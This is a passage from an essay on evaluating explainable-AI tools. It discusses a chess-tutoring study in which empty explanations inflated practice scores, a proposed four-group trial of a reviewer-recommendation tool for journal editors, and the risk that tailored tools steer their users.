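Another group should get a meaningless explanation that looks like the real one. This shows how much of a benefit comes from merely having an explanation, as the random highlights did for fake hotel reviews and the random features did for fraud analysts. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this method to study how people learn chess tactics. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles, with an assistant recommending a move after each mistake, then up to five test puzzles without help. One group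 saw only the recommended moves. Another also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The last group got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

The score for each puzzle rewarded people for solving it quickly and with few moves:

| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves only | 0.119 | 0.110 |
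| With empty explanations | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| With useful explanations | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The group with empty explanations did significantly better on the practice puzzles than the group with none, but significantly worse on the test than the group with useful explanations. Someone who saw only the practice results might have recommended the empty explanations. A survey would not have revealed the problem either, because the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the assistant had explained its moves.

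The evidence for the useful explanations is incomplete, because their advantage over recommended moves alone was not significant. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and an explanation such as "This forks the king and rook" states a fact about the board. The experiment therefore supports task-specific assistance more than explanations of a model.

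### A trial with editors

For the reviewer tool, these lessons suggest a trial with four groups of editors, who would see:

- the current list with affinity scores;
- the list and the evidence table;
- the list and an explanation of each score;
- the list and a table that looks the same but contains papers picked at random from each candidate's publications.

The main outcome would be the share of chosen reviewers who are suitable, which could be judged using expertise ratings like those Stelmakh et al. collected. The designer would also measure how long each choice takes, and include enough papers for which the highest score or the evidence table points to the wrong person. Using papers that have already been reviewed would prevent the random table from harming any authors.

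Such a trial has to be fairly large. If 60% of the reviewers chosen with the current list are suitable, and the journal would consider 70% a worthwhile improvement, the trial needs about 350 choices in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An editor who handles ten papers makes 30 choices, so each group needs at least 12 editors, and in practice more, because choices by the same editor tend to be alike.

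### Are tailored tools too expensive?

All this takes more work than adding SHAP to a screen. The extra work may not be justified for a decision that few people make or that matters little, and showing nothing extra could be sensible there. But a standard explanation also needs testing if people will rely on it, so using one mostly saves development work.

Some of the tailoring can be automated. *MERIT* used a language model to write rubrics for 1,497 papers, which would have taken experts a long time. Lai and colleagues' shared filter likewise avoided the extra work that personal filters had required. The specification may also lead to something simple. Kim and colleagues' testers particularly liked R2P2's list of relevant titles, which takes much less work to build than a new explanation method.

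We may also learn nothing about one task from a tool made for another, but standard methods have this problem too. Nofshin and colleagues point out that LIME was best for what-if questions in Chen and colleagues' study, while an earlier study of such questions had favored a method based on typical examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building general knowledge from a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the users' performance in each cell. Statistical analysis could reveal which tasks resemble each other, perhaps because they allow similar amounts of time or involve users with similar expertise. A designer could then start with the method that had worked for the most similar task. Filling in the table would be expensive, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge, because every cell requires a test in a real application. Publishing the specification with each result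 would at least let others judge whether their own task was similar. For instance, an editor's evidence table might work for choosing grant reviewers but would be a poor starting point for a fraud analyst with one minute per payment.

### Can a tailored tool steer its users?

A designer who selects information for people can influence what they decide. Lai and colleagues ask how to choose a panel that represents all users, and how to keep developers from deliberately misrepresenting users. The editor's rubric raises the same problem, because if it always requires several publications on exactly the paper's topic, it will favor established researchers over newcomers who could judge the work well.

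Model explanations can steer people too, as the SHAP highlights in the news experiment apparently did. But a fixed calculation determines what they show, whereas the designer of a tailored tool chooses what counts as relevant and may have an interest in the outcome. For example, an online shop could fill a display with reasons to buy and describe it as help for the customer.

The editor should be able to change the rubric, see the candidates it ranks low and open the full list of publications. The trial can include papers for which the rubric is wrong, to test whether editors notice. The journal can also compare the reviewers editors choose with and without the tool. If the reviewers are all suitable but come from the same few laboratories, the tool has met its specification but is still doing harm, so the journal should add this outcome to its definition of failure.
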